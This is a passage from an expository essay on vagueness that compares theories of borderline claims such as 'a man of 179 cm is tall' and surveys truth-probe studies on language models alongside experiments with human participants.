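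Changing the context provides a further test. Replacing "a man" with "a basketball player" should move the whole curve, but a change that doesn't affect the meaning, such as a typo, should not. The theories also differ on what should happen if the model is told that a man of 178 cm is tall. In the boundary model, this rules out every cut-off above 178 cm and raises the credence that a man of 176 cm is tall from 0.21 to 0.21/0.34, or about 0.61. On the supervaluationist view, the man of 178 cm becomes clearly tall, but the man of 176 cm can remain borderline. In the degree model, the man of 176 cm is still tall to degree 0.3 unless the remark has changed the standard for "tall". This test seems the weakest of the four because any of the theories can allow a remark to change the standard.

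| Test | Boundary model | Degree model | Gap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-axis signal at 180 cm | The same as for an exact limit that the model doesn't know | No signal of ignorance | A signal that unknown exact limits lack |
| "Not tall" at 180 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, with the borderline signal |
| "Tall and not tall" at 180 cm | 0 | 0.5 with the minimum rule; 0 with Edgington's degrees | 0 for supervaluationists; 0.5 with the borderline signal for strong Kleene |
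| Raw curve | One rise, as wide as the uncertainty | A gradual rise | Two rises with a flat stretch between them, unless the edges are gradual |
| A man of 176 cm, after learning that 178 cm is tall | Rises from 0.21 to 0.61 | Stays at 0.3, unless the standard changes | Stays borderline, unless the standard changes |

### Plausibility, wording and unused information

These tests assume that the probe measures truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may instead track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, found that language models also have linear representations that separate possible events from impossible and nonsensical ones. Truth and plausibility differ at the top of a series of heights, where a man of 230 cm is very tall but also very rare. If the score for "tall" drops as height increases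 from 200 to 230 cm, the probe is probably picking up plausibility.

Wording is a bigger problem, because the only thing that changes along the series is a number. Garg treats the wording-only baseline as a floor and compares a probe with both this floor and a ceiling, which is the best possible result:

share of the available gain = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the transfer of Marks and Tegmark's probes from number comparisons to Spanish translations, this gives (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%. A probe trained on heights labelled "tall" and "not tall" could show almost no such gain, because a classifier that sees only the digits could learn the same labels. Training the probe on other subjects and using the heights only for testing would be much better.

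The way we write numbers can also create a false step in a probe's score. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that activations along a number scale are distorted where the numbers gain a digit. Heights from 150 to 200 cm all have three digits, but in feet and inches, the inches gain a digit between 5 feet 9 inches and 5 feet 10 inches, at about 178 cm, in the middle of the borderline region. A jump there can be attributed to "tall" only if it also appears when the heights are in centimetres.

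Small changes in phrasing can affect probe results even for plain facts. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, rearranged their word order and translated them into French and Spanish. Across more than 2,000 probes on ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like ordinary writing. The probes were retrained on the altered statements, so the loss of separation reflected changes in the models' activations and not just a failure of the probes to transfer. "A man of 180 cm is tall and not tall" is already an unusual sentence, so a middling score for it might reflect its oddness. "A man of 180 cm is tall or not tall" would be a useful comparison because it is nearly as odd but true on several of the theories.

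A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, into thousands of features. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely they matched a truth probe and then by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". About 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features on the probe list only and 1% for random features.

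Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a related split in three models. They built a continuous range of directions between the difference in means and one that also adjusts for how much the activations vary within each group. The adjusted directions were better for detecting truthfulness and sentiment, while those nearer the difference in means were better for changing the model's behaviour. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So a researcher who finds an off-axis signal for borderline claims would still need to test whether it affects behaviour, by adding it to the activations for a clear claim and seeing whether the model starts to hedge.

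*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that a truth probe can fail even when another linear probe could recover the truth from the same activations. So if one probe doesn't distinguish borderline claims from unknown facts, the model may still represent them differently.

### From a model's representation to the meaning of "tall"

If all four tests favoured the degree model, it would follow that a language model represents tallness by degrees, but not that "A man of 180 cm is tall" is half true. A smooth curve can also come from speakers who each have an exact but different cut-off. A language model that learned from their writing how often they apply "tall" to each height could acquire a graded representation, even though no speaker thinks truth comes in degrees.

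*Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (2015) makes a similar distinction using the example of Zora, who sometimes says that a given number is close to 1 and sometimes doesn't. "Zora says that 0.9 is close to 1 with probability 0.7" is an ordinary claim about Zora. Joining two such claims with "and" gives a sentence that is true exactly when both claims are true, so they need no special logic. The claim about Zora doesn't imply that "0.9 is close to 1" is true to degree 0.7.

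An epistemicist could accept any result from the four tests. Williamson holds that a community's use of "tall" fixes a sharp boundary for the word in a way that nobody can trace. A model could record that use in great detail and still misrepresent tallness as a matter of degree. Supervaluationists are in a similar position because their theory explains what makes a sentence true, not how a speaker stores it.

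Results about representation matter more for theories that are also meant to explain how people use vague words. Égré's proposal that people compare a noisy impression of height with a threshold is partly a claim about psychology, so evidence about people could refute it. Evidence about language models is less direct, because a model learns from what people write and may reproduce their pattern of judgments through a different process. This evidence could still be useful as a summary of how people use "tall", and every theory on which meaning depends on use has to accommodate how people use the word.

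### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run a truth probe along a sorites series, for "tall" or any other vague word. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) covers a related subject. It asks models to rate claims separately for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, and one of its examples is the inference that John is tall because his height is 1.75 metres. It predicts high truth and moderate indeterminacy for such claims, and low truth and very high indeterminacy for claims that nobody can check, such as that the number of stars is even. But the models give these ratings in their written answers, which may not match what their activations contain, and the example uses only one height rather than a series.

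The missing study would need only 366 sentences. It would use a sorites series of 61 heights, from 150 to 210 cm in one-centimetre steps, with six sentences for each height covering "tall", "not tall", "tall and not tall", "short", "taller than 180 cm" and "tall enough to join the club". The probe should be trained on statements about other subjects that are clearly true or false, including negations and conjunctions. The experiment should use several models, because *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that this depends largely on how capable they are.

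## Whether a borderline claim looks like an unknown fact

Epistemicists think "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. If they are right, people asked where tallness begins may respond much as they do when asked for any other exact figure they don't know. Nicolao Bonini, Daniel Osherson, Riccardo Viale and Timothy Williamson tested this idea on Italian students in 1999 by comparing a vague word with an exact but unknown boundary. The same comparison would be useful for language models.

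### Bonini and colleagues' experiments

Bonini and colleagues asked one group of participants, the "truth-judgers", for the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall. They asked another group, the "falsity-judgers", for the greatest height that makes it false. In one of six nearly identical studies, the truth-judgers' answers averaged 179.55 cm and the falsity-judgers' 164.13 cm, a gap of about 15 cm.

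Several theories can explain this gap. Between 164 and 180 cm, the claim that a man is tall may be neither true nor false, or it may be true to an intermediate degree. Epistemicists attribute the gap to caution. Suppose a student thinks the boundary is between 165 and 180 cm. If we ask her for the smallest height that counts as tall, she will give a figure near 180 cm, because a lower one might include men who aren't tall. If we ask her for the greatest height that doesn't count as tall, she will give a figure near 165 cm. Bonini and colleagues cited evidence that people think it is worse to apply a word wrongly than to withhold it wrongly. They thought only the glut theory predicted the opposite result, an overlap between the heights that count as tall and those that don't.

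A seventh study tested the epistemicist explanation directly, using questions about averages. One group gave the smallest height at which a man is at least average height for a 30-year-old Italian, and another gave the greatest height at which he is below average. The study included similar questions about age and film length.

| Boundary | Mean smallest value that qualifies | Mean greatest value that doesn't | Gap |
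|---|---|---|---|
| "Tall" | 179.55 cm | 164.13 cm | 15.42 cm |
| Average height | 171.48 cm | 150.49 cm | 20.99 cm |
| "Old" | 76.59 years | 62.27 years | 14.32 years |
| Average age | 55.67 years | 35.79 years | 19.88 years |
| "Long" (of a film) | 165.16 min | 121.96 min | 43.20 min |
| Average film length | 131.07 min | 83.67 min | 47.40 min |

An average is an exact number, so the gap for average height seems to come from the students not knowing that number. Since "tall" produced the same pattern, Bonini and colleagues concluded that people also represent "tall" as having a sharp boundary whose location they are unsure of. Theories that use truth-value gaps or degrees of truth also fit the results for "tall", so the researchers relied on separate theoretical arguments to reject them.

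The table's average of 150.49 cm is very low for the greatest height at which an Italian man is below average, and the standard deviation of those answers was 33 cm. A few students probably gave absurdly low heights, which would have widened the gap between the two groups' averages. Bonini and colleagues used a statistical test that compares the ranks of the answers, so it shows that one group tended to give higher answers but not how far apart the averages were.

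### A question with two readings

In *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach argue that the wording of the questions produced the gaps. The instructions asked for the smallest height that makes "tall" true, but the sentence students had to complete said only that a man is tall if his height is at least a certain number of centimetres. Someone who thinks tallness begins at 170 cm can truthfully write 180, or even 500, because all men of at least those heights are tall. A student who wanted to avoid a contentious answer could therefore choose a safer number.

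To test this, they recruited 713 undergraduates in Calgary and Toronto. Some answered English versions of the original questions. Others answered a single question that asked only for the smallest or greatest value. Each cell below gives the mean smallest value that qualifies, followed by the mean greatest value that doesn't:

| Boundary | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Tall" | 182.49 / 177.30 cm (gap) | 166.88 / 173.53 cm (overlap) |
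| Average height | 173.52 / 170.31 cm (gap) | 164.9 / 167.67 cm (overlap) |
| "Old" | 58.60 / 52.30 years (gap) | 38.71 / 43.65 years (no significant difference) |
| Average age | 31.76 / 35.24 years (no significant difference) | 33.99 / 41.16 years (overlap) |
| "Long" (of a film) | 144.47 / 124.08 min (gap) | 99.38 / 106.64 min (no significant difference) |
| Average film length | 71.26 / 67.78 min (no significant difference) | 77.68 / 78.25 min (no significant difference) |

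With the revised wording, every gap disappeared. Even with the original wording, the match between vague words and averages held only for height. "Old" and "long" produced gaps, but average age and average film length did not. This mismatch seems to weaken the epistemicist reading more than the ambiguity does, because the argument depends on vague words and exact boundaries producing the same pattern.

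By Bonini and colleagues' reasoning, the overlap for "tall" would support truth-value gluts. Serchuk and colleagues refuse to draw this conclusion, and they seem right to. The falsity-judgers' answers for "tall" had a standard deviation of 68 cm, so some of them must have been implausible. The truth-judgers' average answer would count a man as tall at 166.88 cm, a height that other students in the same project considered below average. The ambiguity theory also predicted that removing the incentive to play safe would raise the falsity-judgers' answers, but they fell slightly. The experiment shows that the gaps depend on the wording, but it doesn't fully explain why.

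Asking for the smallest height that counts as tall also assumes that there is one. Some participants left the question blank or wrote that it was absurd. Serchuk and colleagues point out that even on Williamson's theory, nobody is justified in giving an answer, since nobody can know where the boundary lies.

Alxatib and Pelletier reinterpret the original data as partial support for truth-value gaps. On a gap theory, people judging truth stop where "tall" is no longer true, people judging falsity stop where it is no longer false, and "tall" is neither true nor false of the heights in between. This explains the result for "tall" without appealing to caution. It is less clear why average height should also produce a gap, since every man is either at least as tall as the average or not.

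A gap theorist could reply that the students understood "average" vaguely. Serchuk and colleagues give the example of Robert, who reads that the average Italian is 177.75 cm tall and then describes Marco, who is 176.15 cm, as "average height". Robert isn't making a mistake, because in conversation the phrase usually means "about average". The questions in the seventh study encouraged this reading by describing the men as neither too tall nor too short. If the students read "average" this way, the study compared one vague boundary with another. But Serchuk and colleagues also reject the gap theorists' interpretation of the results, because they think the experiments are too flawed to support any theory.

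They also argue that similar answers needn't come from similar representations. Suppose we ask one group for the smallest number that equals two plus two and another group for the greatest. Both groups will calculate four, so there will be no gap between their answers. If we then ask both groups for the average mass of extraterrestrial life, they will guess blindly, and on average there will again be no gap. A single score from a truth probe can hide the same kind of difference. But activations contain much more information than one score, and a probe with a third category can use some of it.

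### A probe with three answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. A statement counts as true if the model's knowledge supports it enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation enough, and neither otherwise. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a claim with a probability of 0.95 counts as true, and one with a probability of 0.5 counts as neither.

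This definition concerns the model's support for a claim, not whether the claim has a truth value. Suppose a model treats "tall" as having a hidden boundary and is 50% confident that a man of 180 cm is above it. The claim that he is tall then counts as "neither", just as it would in a model that represented it as a truth-value gap. Even a perfect probe for this category would therefore not distinguish a hidden boundary from a truth-value gap.

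The probe is called sAwMIL, short for "sparse-aware multiple-instance learning". Most truth probes read only the last token of a statement, but sAwMIL looks at all the tokens and learns which ones matter. It consists of three separate probes, one for each answer. The "true" probe learns to distinguish true statements from everything else, in four steps:

1. Treat each statement as a bag of tokens with a single label. True statements are positive, and false and "neither" statements are negative.
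2. Train a classifier on the bags. It looks for a dividing surface with at least one token of every true statement on the positive side and all the tokens of the other statements on the negative side.
3. Use this classifier to score every token in the true statements. Select those with the highest scores, but only from the part of the sentence that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", this is "Latvia", since the earlier words don't yet say anything true or false.
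4. Train a second classifier on individual tokens, with the selected tokens as positive examples and all the others as negative ones. Its weights define the "true" direction.

The "false" and "neither" probes go through the same steps with different positive examples. To combine the three scores, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad rescale each score to a number z and convert the results into probabilities:

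p(true) = e^z(true) / (e^z(true) + e^z(false) + e^z(neither))

The formulas for "false" and "neither" have the same denominator. If the rescaled scores are 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

These numbers may still be unreliable as measures of confidence, so the last stage uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. The researchers hold back some labelled statements and check how low the correct label's score tends to fall. They use those results to choose a cut-off, then keep every label that scores above it for a new statement. With a 90% reliability target, the set will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. A set containing only "true" is a confident answer, while a set containing "true" and "neither" expresses uncertainty. An empty set means the statement is too unusual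 to classify. The guarantee applies to new statements of the same kind as those held back, so it wouldn't cover "A man of 179 cm is tall" if all the held-back statements were about cities.

### The third signal

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the method on 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote more than 22,000 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half were negated.

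Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let ordinary true/false probes abstain by counting a statement as "neither" whenever conformal prediction didn't select exactly one of "true" and "false". The probes still did poorly on "neither" statements, often classifying them confidently as true or false. Probes trained on all three categories did much better, and sAwMIL transferred best to subjects it hadn't been trained on. Asking the models directly was less reliable because they tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

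The researchers conclude that models encode a third signal, distinct from true and false. The geometry of the probes supports this. If "neither" statements lay halfway along a line from false to true, we would expect the "true" and "false" probes to point in nearly opposite directions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured the effective rank of the two directions, which is 1 if they lie on the same line and 2 if they are at right angles. It was 1.93 for sAwMIL, which suggests that the "neither" statements lie off the true-false axis, as borderline claims do in the toy gap model.

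There is also some evidence that the models use the "true" direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stopped each statement just before its final words and moved the activation along that direction. They then compared how much this changed the probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length. The difference, in standardised units, was 0.44 for sAwMIL and 0.16 for the difference-in-means probe. They tested only directions for truth, so the results don't show that the models use the "neither" signal.

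### Invented cities, drugs and words

The "neither" statements use invented names, which a program generated by imitating the letter patterns of real names. Examples are "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia" and "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging". These statements are not vague, so the third signal is not direct evidence about vagueness.

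Invented names are a sensible way to study missing knowledge. Researchers rarely know exactly what text a model was trained on, so they can't be sure it has never encountered an obscure real city. They can be much more confident that it has learned nothing about an invented one, such as Staakess. There are no facts about Staakess for a model to miss, but the model may be unable to tell an invented city from a real one that is absent from its training data.

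"A man of 179 cm is tall" is unclear for a different reason. Every word is familiar, and the model has probably seen "tall" applied to thousands of people. If the "neither" probe detects unfamiliar names, it will give this sentence a low score whether or not the model treats it as borderline. A high score would be more informative because unfamiliar names couldn't explain it, but it would still be compatible with epistemicism, under which the model might represent the claim as an ordinary unknown.

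Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad are partly aware of this problem and list contested and underspecified claims among those a true/false probe can't handle. But to ensure their probe measured truth, they used only simple statements with clear, checkable answers for the "true" and "false" categories. They acknowledge that the invented statements may not capture how models represent ambiguous or context-dependent claims.

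### Bikini Bottom and Norminsk

In a follow-up study, *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested whether all "neither" statements are alike by adding statements about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and "Snozzberry is a type of berry". Like statements about the invented city of Norminsk, these have no real-world truth value on the researchers' definition, but the models have probably read about Bikini Bottom many times.

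In the same 16 models, activations for statements with invented names were relatively close to those for ordinary true and false statements, while activations for fictional statements were further away. Spelling doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the fictional words differed most from ordinary ones in the word-definition set, where the activations differed least.

Dies and colleagues then measured how much each kind of statement disturbed the boundary around "true". They trained sAwMIL to distinguish true statements from all others. Next they moved the invented-name statements into the "true" category, retrained the probe, and counted the genuinely true statements that it no longer classified as true. They did the same with the fictional statements, and also with random activations as a comparison:

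| Subject | Invented names | Fiction | Random activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Medical uses | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

The invented-name statements caused the most disruption in every subject. Part of the difference may come from the number of statements of each type. The city set, for example, contains 1,752 statements with invented names and 700 about fiction. But this is unlikely to explain the result for word definitions, where the imbalance is proportionally smaller (3,500 and 2,448).

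They also ran a version without probes. They put 100 statements of one kind before a question that asked the model whether a true statement was true, false or neither. With invented names, the model stopped answering "true" for 21% to 36% of the true statements, compared with 18% to 26% with fiction. The two kinds of statement differed much less than they did with probes, and putting 100 irrelevant sentences before a question may account for some of the change.

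Fictional statements and statements with invented names are both labeled "neither" but occupy different parts of the activation space, so it is unsafe to assume there is a single "neither" signal. Vague claims could well occupy another part. Of the three subjects, word definitions may be the closest to vagueness, since two words can be near-synonyms without clearly being synonyms. For example, the dataset labels "Hoagy is a synonym of an Italian sandwich" as true, but this is less clear-cut than a city's location. This may help explain why the boundary around "true" was so easy to disturb for word definitions, although obscure vocabulary could have the same effect.

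### "Neither" as suspended belief

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, explicitly treat "neither" as a kind of ignorance. They interpret the sAwMIL answers "true", "false" and "neither" as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. Their "neither" statements are again about invented things.

They wanted to know how well a model's beliefs hold up when it considers them alongside other claims that it hasn't rejected. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. For a belief P, the researchers define:

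stability of P = the share of other non-rejected claims x for which the probability of P given x stays above the model's threshold for belief

They estimate the probability of P given x by applying a three-way probe to the sentence "Given x, P". If that probability stays above the threshold for 80 of 100 claims x, P's stability is 0.8.

Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, typical stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medical uses and 0.74 for word definitions. Stability was also modestly related to behaviour. The researchers paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model about each one, and then challenged its answer three times. The model's confidence changed more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the differences were small, and only 11 of the 36 were clearly above zero.

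People should suspend belief about a claim concerning an unknown city, but whether they should do the same for a borderline claim depends on the theory of vagueness. An epistemicist suspends belief about whether a man of 179 cm is tall, because she thinks there is a truth that she can't discover. A gap theorist who is sure that the man is a borderline case has nothing left to decide. She rejects both the claim that "he is tall" is true and the claim that it is false. Calling both attitudes "suspended belief" would assume that epistemicism is correct.

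Extending the stability measure to claims in the "neither" category could help separate borderline claims from unknown facts. The model's uncertainty about where Norminsk is should disappear once it reads that Norminsk is in Jamoates, but its uncertainty about whether a man of 179 cm is tall should remain however much more it reads about him.

### Earlier three-way labels

In 2023, *Does It Know?* extended contrast-consistent search, the method for finding truth directions without labels, so that the probe could answer "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false". This removes one obstacle to using the method on borderline claims, since the original version penalises scores midway between true and false. The probe was also more accurate when the statements it called uncertain were excluded.

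The proposal mentions both uncertainty and ambiguity, but the dataset built to test it concerns missing knowledge. It contains true and altered facts from dated news articles. A model couldn't have learned facts about events after its training cutoff. Statements about these events are better examples of ignorance than statements about invented cities, because the events are real and each statement is either true or false, but they don't show how a model represents vague words.

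Vague claims did appear in a dataset from the same year, but mixed with many other kinds. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, were studying red-teaming, the practice of searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. They wanted to find prompts that made GPT-3 produce obvious falsehoods, so they asked paid workers to label 20,000 of its statements. Many of the statements were neither clearly true nor clearly false, which led them to add a "neither" category. The instructions put several kinds of statement in it:

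- vague claims, such as "Rice is a healthier grain than wheat"
- opinions, such as "New York City is a wonderful city"
- claims without enough context, such as "Customers enjoy the new system"
- little-known facts, such as "The world's smallest mammal is the bumblebee bat"
- incomplete sentences

The instructions handle vagueness rather well. According to them, "Vegetables are healthier than candy" is reasonably true, even though it uses the same vague word as the claim about rice. So the workers were meant to reject a sentence with a vague word only when the word has no clear application. But they were also told to choose "neither" if they would be unsurprised to learn that a statement was correct or incorrect, which is a test for ignorance.

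The final labels mix these categories further. Two workers labelled each statement, and if one chose "true" and the other "false", Casper and colleagues counted it as "neither". About 18% of the statements were labelled "neither" in the end. Direct disagreements made up 11.7% of the dataset, so both workers chose "neither" for only about 6%. Disagreement is a common sign of a borderline case, but it can also mean that one worker knew a fact and the other didn't. ChatGPT-3.5-turbo labelled 38% of the same statements "neither".

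A probe trained on these labels might learn to detect opinions, obscure facts, incomplete sentences or anything else that people find hard to label. The dataset would be more useful if someone sorted the "neither" statements by the reason for the label. That would give researchers naturally occurring vague claims and unknown facts from the same source.

### Asking models about one vague claim and one unknown fact

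Mason (2026), in *From Scalars to Tensors*, directly compares vagueness with ignorance, but in models' written answers rather than their activations. Five models from different companies rated the five test statements from *Breaking the Chains of Probability* from 0 to 1 for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. The statements include the claims that the number of stars is even and that John is 1.75 metres tall and therefore tall.

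Mistral Medium 3.1 usually rated the claim about the number of stars 0 for truth, 1 for indeterminacy and 0 for falsity. It gave nearly the same ratings to "This sentence is false" and "It will rain in New York tomorrow", but not to the claim about John. Mason then asked the models to list what they couldn't evaluate and to rate how serious each problem was. Mistral's seriousness ratings averaged 0.51 for the claim about John and 0.76 for the claim about the number of stars.

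This suggests that Mistral describes the two statements differently, but it is weak evidence about vagueness in general. There is only one statement of each kind, and they differ in many other ways. Nobody could count the stars, whereas the claim about John gives his height. The claim about John is also an argument with a "therefore" in it, so a model might flag a problem with the inference without treating John as a borderline case. Mason also found that the lists of problems for the two statements had a word overlap of only about 9%. We would expect a low overlap when one list is about stars and the other about height, even if the model treated both as cases of ignorance.

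### Vague and unknown claims in one probe

None of these studies applies the same probe to vague claims and to exact claims with unknown answers. The comparison needs statements that match in subject, length and familiarity. Bonini and colleagues' three subjects would work well:

| Subject | Settled | Exact but unknown | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | A man of 179 cm is taller than 170 cm. | A man of 179 cm is tall enough to join Tom's club. | A man of 179 cm is tall. |
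| Age | A man of 60 is older than 50. | A man of 60 is older than Tom's landlord. | A man of 60 is old. |
| Films | A film of 130 minutes is longer than two hours. | A film of 130 minutes is longer than Tom's favourite film. | A film of 130 minutes is long. |

Every word here is familiar, so the probe can't rely on strange names. The unknown boundaries are also clearly exact, which avoids the problem with "average". The settled column would also need false statements, so that "settled" doesn't just mean "true".

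Researchers could then train one probe to distinguish unknown claims from settled ones, and another to distinguish borderline claims from settled ones. They should train each probe on two subjects and test it on the third, or it may just learn particular phrases such as "Tom's". They should also test each probe on the other kind of claim. If both probes transfer fully, the model represents the two kinds of claim in a similar way, as Bonini and colleagues thought people did. If each probe works well on its own kind of claim but does not transfer to the other, the model represents them differently. Partial transfer might mean that the two kinds of claim share a general signal for uncertainty but also have their own signals.

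A probe that transfers between unknown facts and borderline claims might only be detecting that people usually hedge such claims, or that neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer. Testing the probe on opinions and statements about fiction would help to check this. If it also responds to "New York City is a wonderful city", it is probably detecting something broader than ignorance of a boundary.

The experimenter could also give the model more information and check which signals disappear. Telling the model that Tom's club admits men of 175 cm and over should remove the signal for the claim about the club. Telling it more about the man of 179 cm, such as his weight and shoe size, should leave the signal for "tall" in place. If that signal disappears too, the probe was probably detecting a lack of detail.

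It would be best to run the test on models both before and after they are trained to follow instructions. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) argues that pretrained models contain several kinds of uncertainty, and that further training can usefully unify them, for instance by teaching the model a special "I don't know" token. Vague and unknown claims might therefore have separate signals before instruction training and a shared one after it. The similarity would then come from how the model was taught to respond, and would be poor evidence that vagueness is a kind of ignorance.

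If borderline claims and unknown facts produced different signals, that would count against the hypothesis Bonini and colleagues tested, that we represent vague words the same way as exact words with unknown boundaries. It would be less of a problem for epistemicism itself. Williamson holds that our ignorance of where "tall" begins has a special source, so an epistemicist could expect a model to distinguish that ignorance from not knowing a club's rules.

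## How people and models judge a borderline claim, its negation and the two together

Theories of vagueness differ more on "He is tall and he is not tall" than on "He is tall". When the man is borderline tall, epistemicists and supervaluationists count the combined sentence as false, fuzzy logic makes it at most half true, and the Logic of Paradox (LP) makes it both true and false. In experiments, many ordinary speakers agree with such sentences, which Ripley calls borderline contradictions.

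### Five men in a line-up

Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of five men in what looked like a police line-up. The men appeared to be 5′4″, 5′7″, 5′11″, 6′2″ and 6′6″ (about 163, 170, 180, 188 and 198 cm). For each man, the students marked four sentences as "true", "false" or "can't tell". They agreed almost unanimously that the tallest man was tall and the shortest was not, but the man of 5′11″ divided them:

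| Sentence about the man of 5′11″ | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

The students were more willing to reject a claim than to accept its negation. While 44.7% rejected "He is tall", only 25.0% accepted "He is not tall", and while 67.1% rejected "He is not tall", only 46.1% accepted "He is tall". In classical logic, anyone who thinks a sentence is false should think its negation is true, so the percentages in each pair should match. Gap theories predict the difference, provided that students who thought a sentence was neither true nor false marked it "false" because the form had no better option.

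Epistemicists could again appeal to caution, as Bonini and colleagues did, and say that students who are unsure whether a word applies prefer not to use it. Alxatib and Pelletier reply that a cautious student could have chosen "can't tell", but fewer than one in ten did so for either simple sentence. This reply is not decisive, since some students may have seen "can't tell" as giving up. Their better reply is that a cautious student who follows classical logic should also reject "tall and not tall", but more students accepted that sentence than rejected it.

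Gap theories don't predict this result either, because "tall and not tall" is never true in supervaluationism or the strong Kleene tables. LP predicts that people will accept it, but LP also counts "He is tall" and "He is not tall" as true, and only three of the 76 students accepted both. Of the 16 students who rejected both, 11 accepted "tall and not tall". No truth table in these theories allows that, because an "and" sentence never gets a higher value than either of its parts.

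### Two readings of "tall"

Alxatib and Pelletier explain the pattern with a pragmatic rule, meaning a rule about how listeners work out what a speaker intends. They propose that "tall" has a strong reading, on which it applies to a man who is tall on every precisification, and a weak reading, on which one precisification is enough. Listeners choose the more informative reading unless it would make the sentence impossible. With cut-offs at 177, 180 and 182 cm, a man of 179 cm gets these verdicts:

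- "He is tall" is false, because he is not tall on every cut-off.
- "He is not tall" is false, because he is tall with the cut-off at 177 cm.
- "He is tall and not tall" could never be true if both parts had to hold on every cut-off. Listeners therefore weaken it to "tall on some cut-offs but not on all", which is true of him.

The 11 students who rejected both the claim and its negation but accepted the two together may therefore have been consistent, because they understood "tall" differently in different sentences. Cobreros and colleagues reach a similar result by distinguishing strict from tolerant truth. On their account, borderline contradictions are true by the tolerant standard, and listeners use that standard when a sentence could not be true by the strict one.

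Alxatib, Pagin and Sauerland (2012) showed in *Acceptable Contradictions* that the account of Cobreros and colleagues gives the wrong truth conditions for some sentences containing "or". An example is "Joe is tall and not tall, or he is rich". This sentence can be strictly true, since Joe may be strictly rich, so a listener who picks one standard for the whole sentence will choose the strict one. But nobody is strictly both tall and not tall, so by that standard the sentence would mean only that Joe is rich.

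Alxatib and colleagues concluded that the explanation should lie in the meanings of "and" and "or", and proposed a logic close to fuzzy logic. Cobreros and colleagues kept the pragmatic approach. In *Pragmatic interpretation of vague expressions*, they added counterexamples to their earlier rule and replaced it with one based on what exactly would make a sentence true. The idea that people shift between a strong and a weak reading seems right, since the 11 students are hard to explain without it, but what triggers the shift is less clear.

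### Circles near squares

Ripley measured agreement on a finer scale. He showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina a slide with seven pairs of shapes. In pair A the circle was as far from the square as the slide allowed, and in pair G the two were touching. Each student received one sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", and rated it for all seven pairs from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

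The average rating was just above 2 at both ends and rose to 4.1 for pair C, close to the scale's midpoint of 4. These averages understate how strongly students agreed at their highest, because they disagreed about which pair was the best borderline case. Students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and the most common was 7, meaning full agreement. In fuzzy logic a contradiction can be at most half true, which seems to fit the 4.1 average but not these higher ratings. A fuzzy logician could say that people choose 7 to express agreement with a half-truth, but would then have to explain what kind of scale could measure degrees of truth.

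Seventy-six students gave ratings that rose to a peak and then fell. Only 14 gave every pair a 1, as we would expect from someone who rejects all contradictions. Another 40 gave ratings that only rose or only fell along the series, perhaps because they ignored half the sentence.

LP predicts the peak, but its defenders have to explain why it wasn't higher. One of them, Ripley, suggests that Western students have learned to avoid contradicting themselves. He cites a study by Huss and Yingli in which Chinese participants were much more willing than Canadians to accept "It's raining and it's not raining" about a borderline case of rain. He admits that the result could also reflect a norm in China that favours contradictions, an explanation that would not help LP.

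Epistemicists and supervaluationists must say that the students who agreed were mistaken, and explain why they made this particular mistake. Sorensen, an epistemicist, holds that competent speakers believe some contradictions, but he means sorites premises such as "If this man is tall, so is the next one". Believing those premises would lead people to treat neighbouring men alike, not to agree most about the men in the middle of the range.

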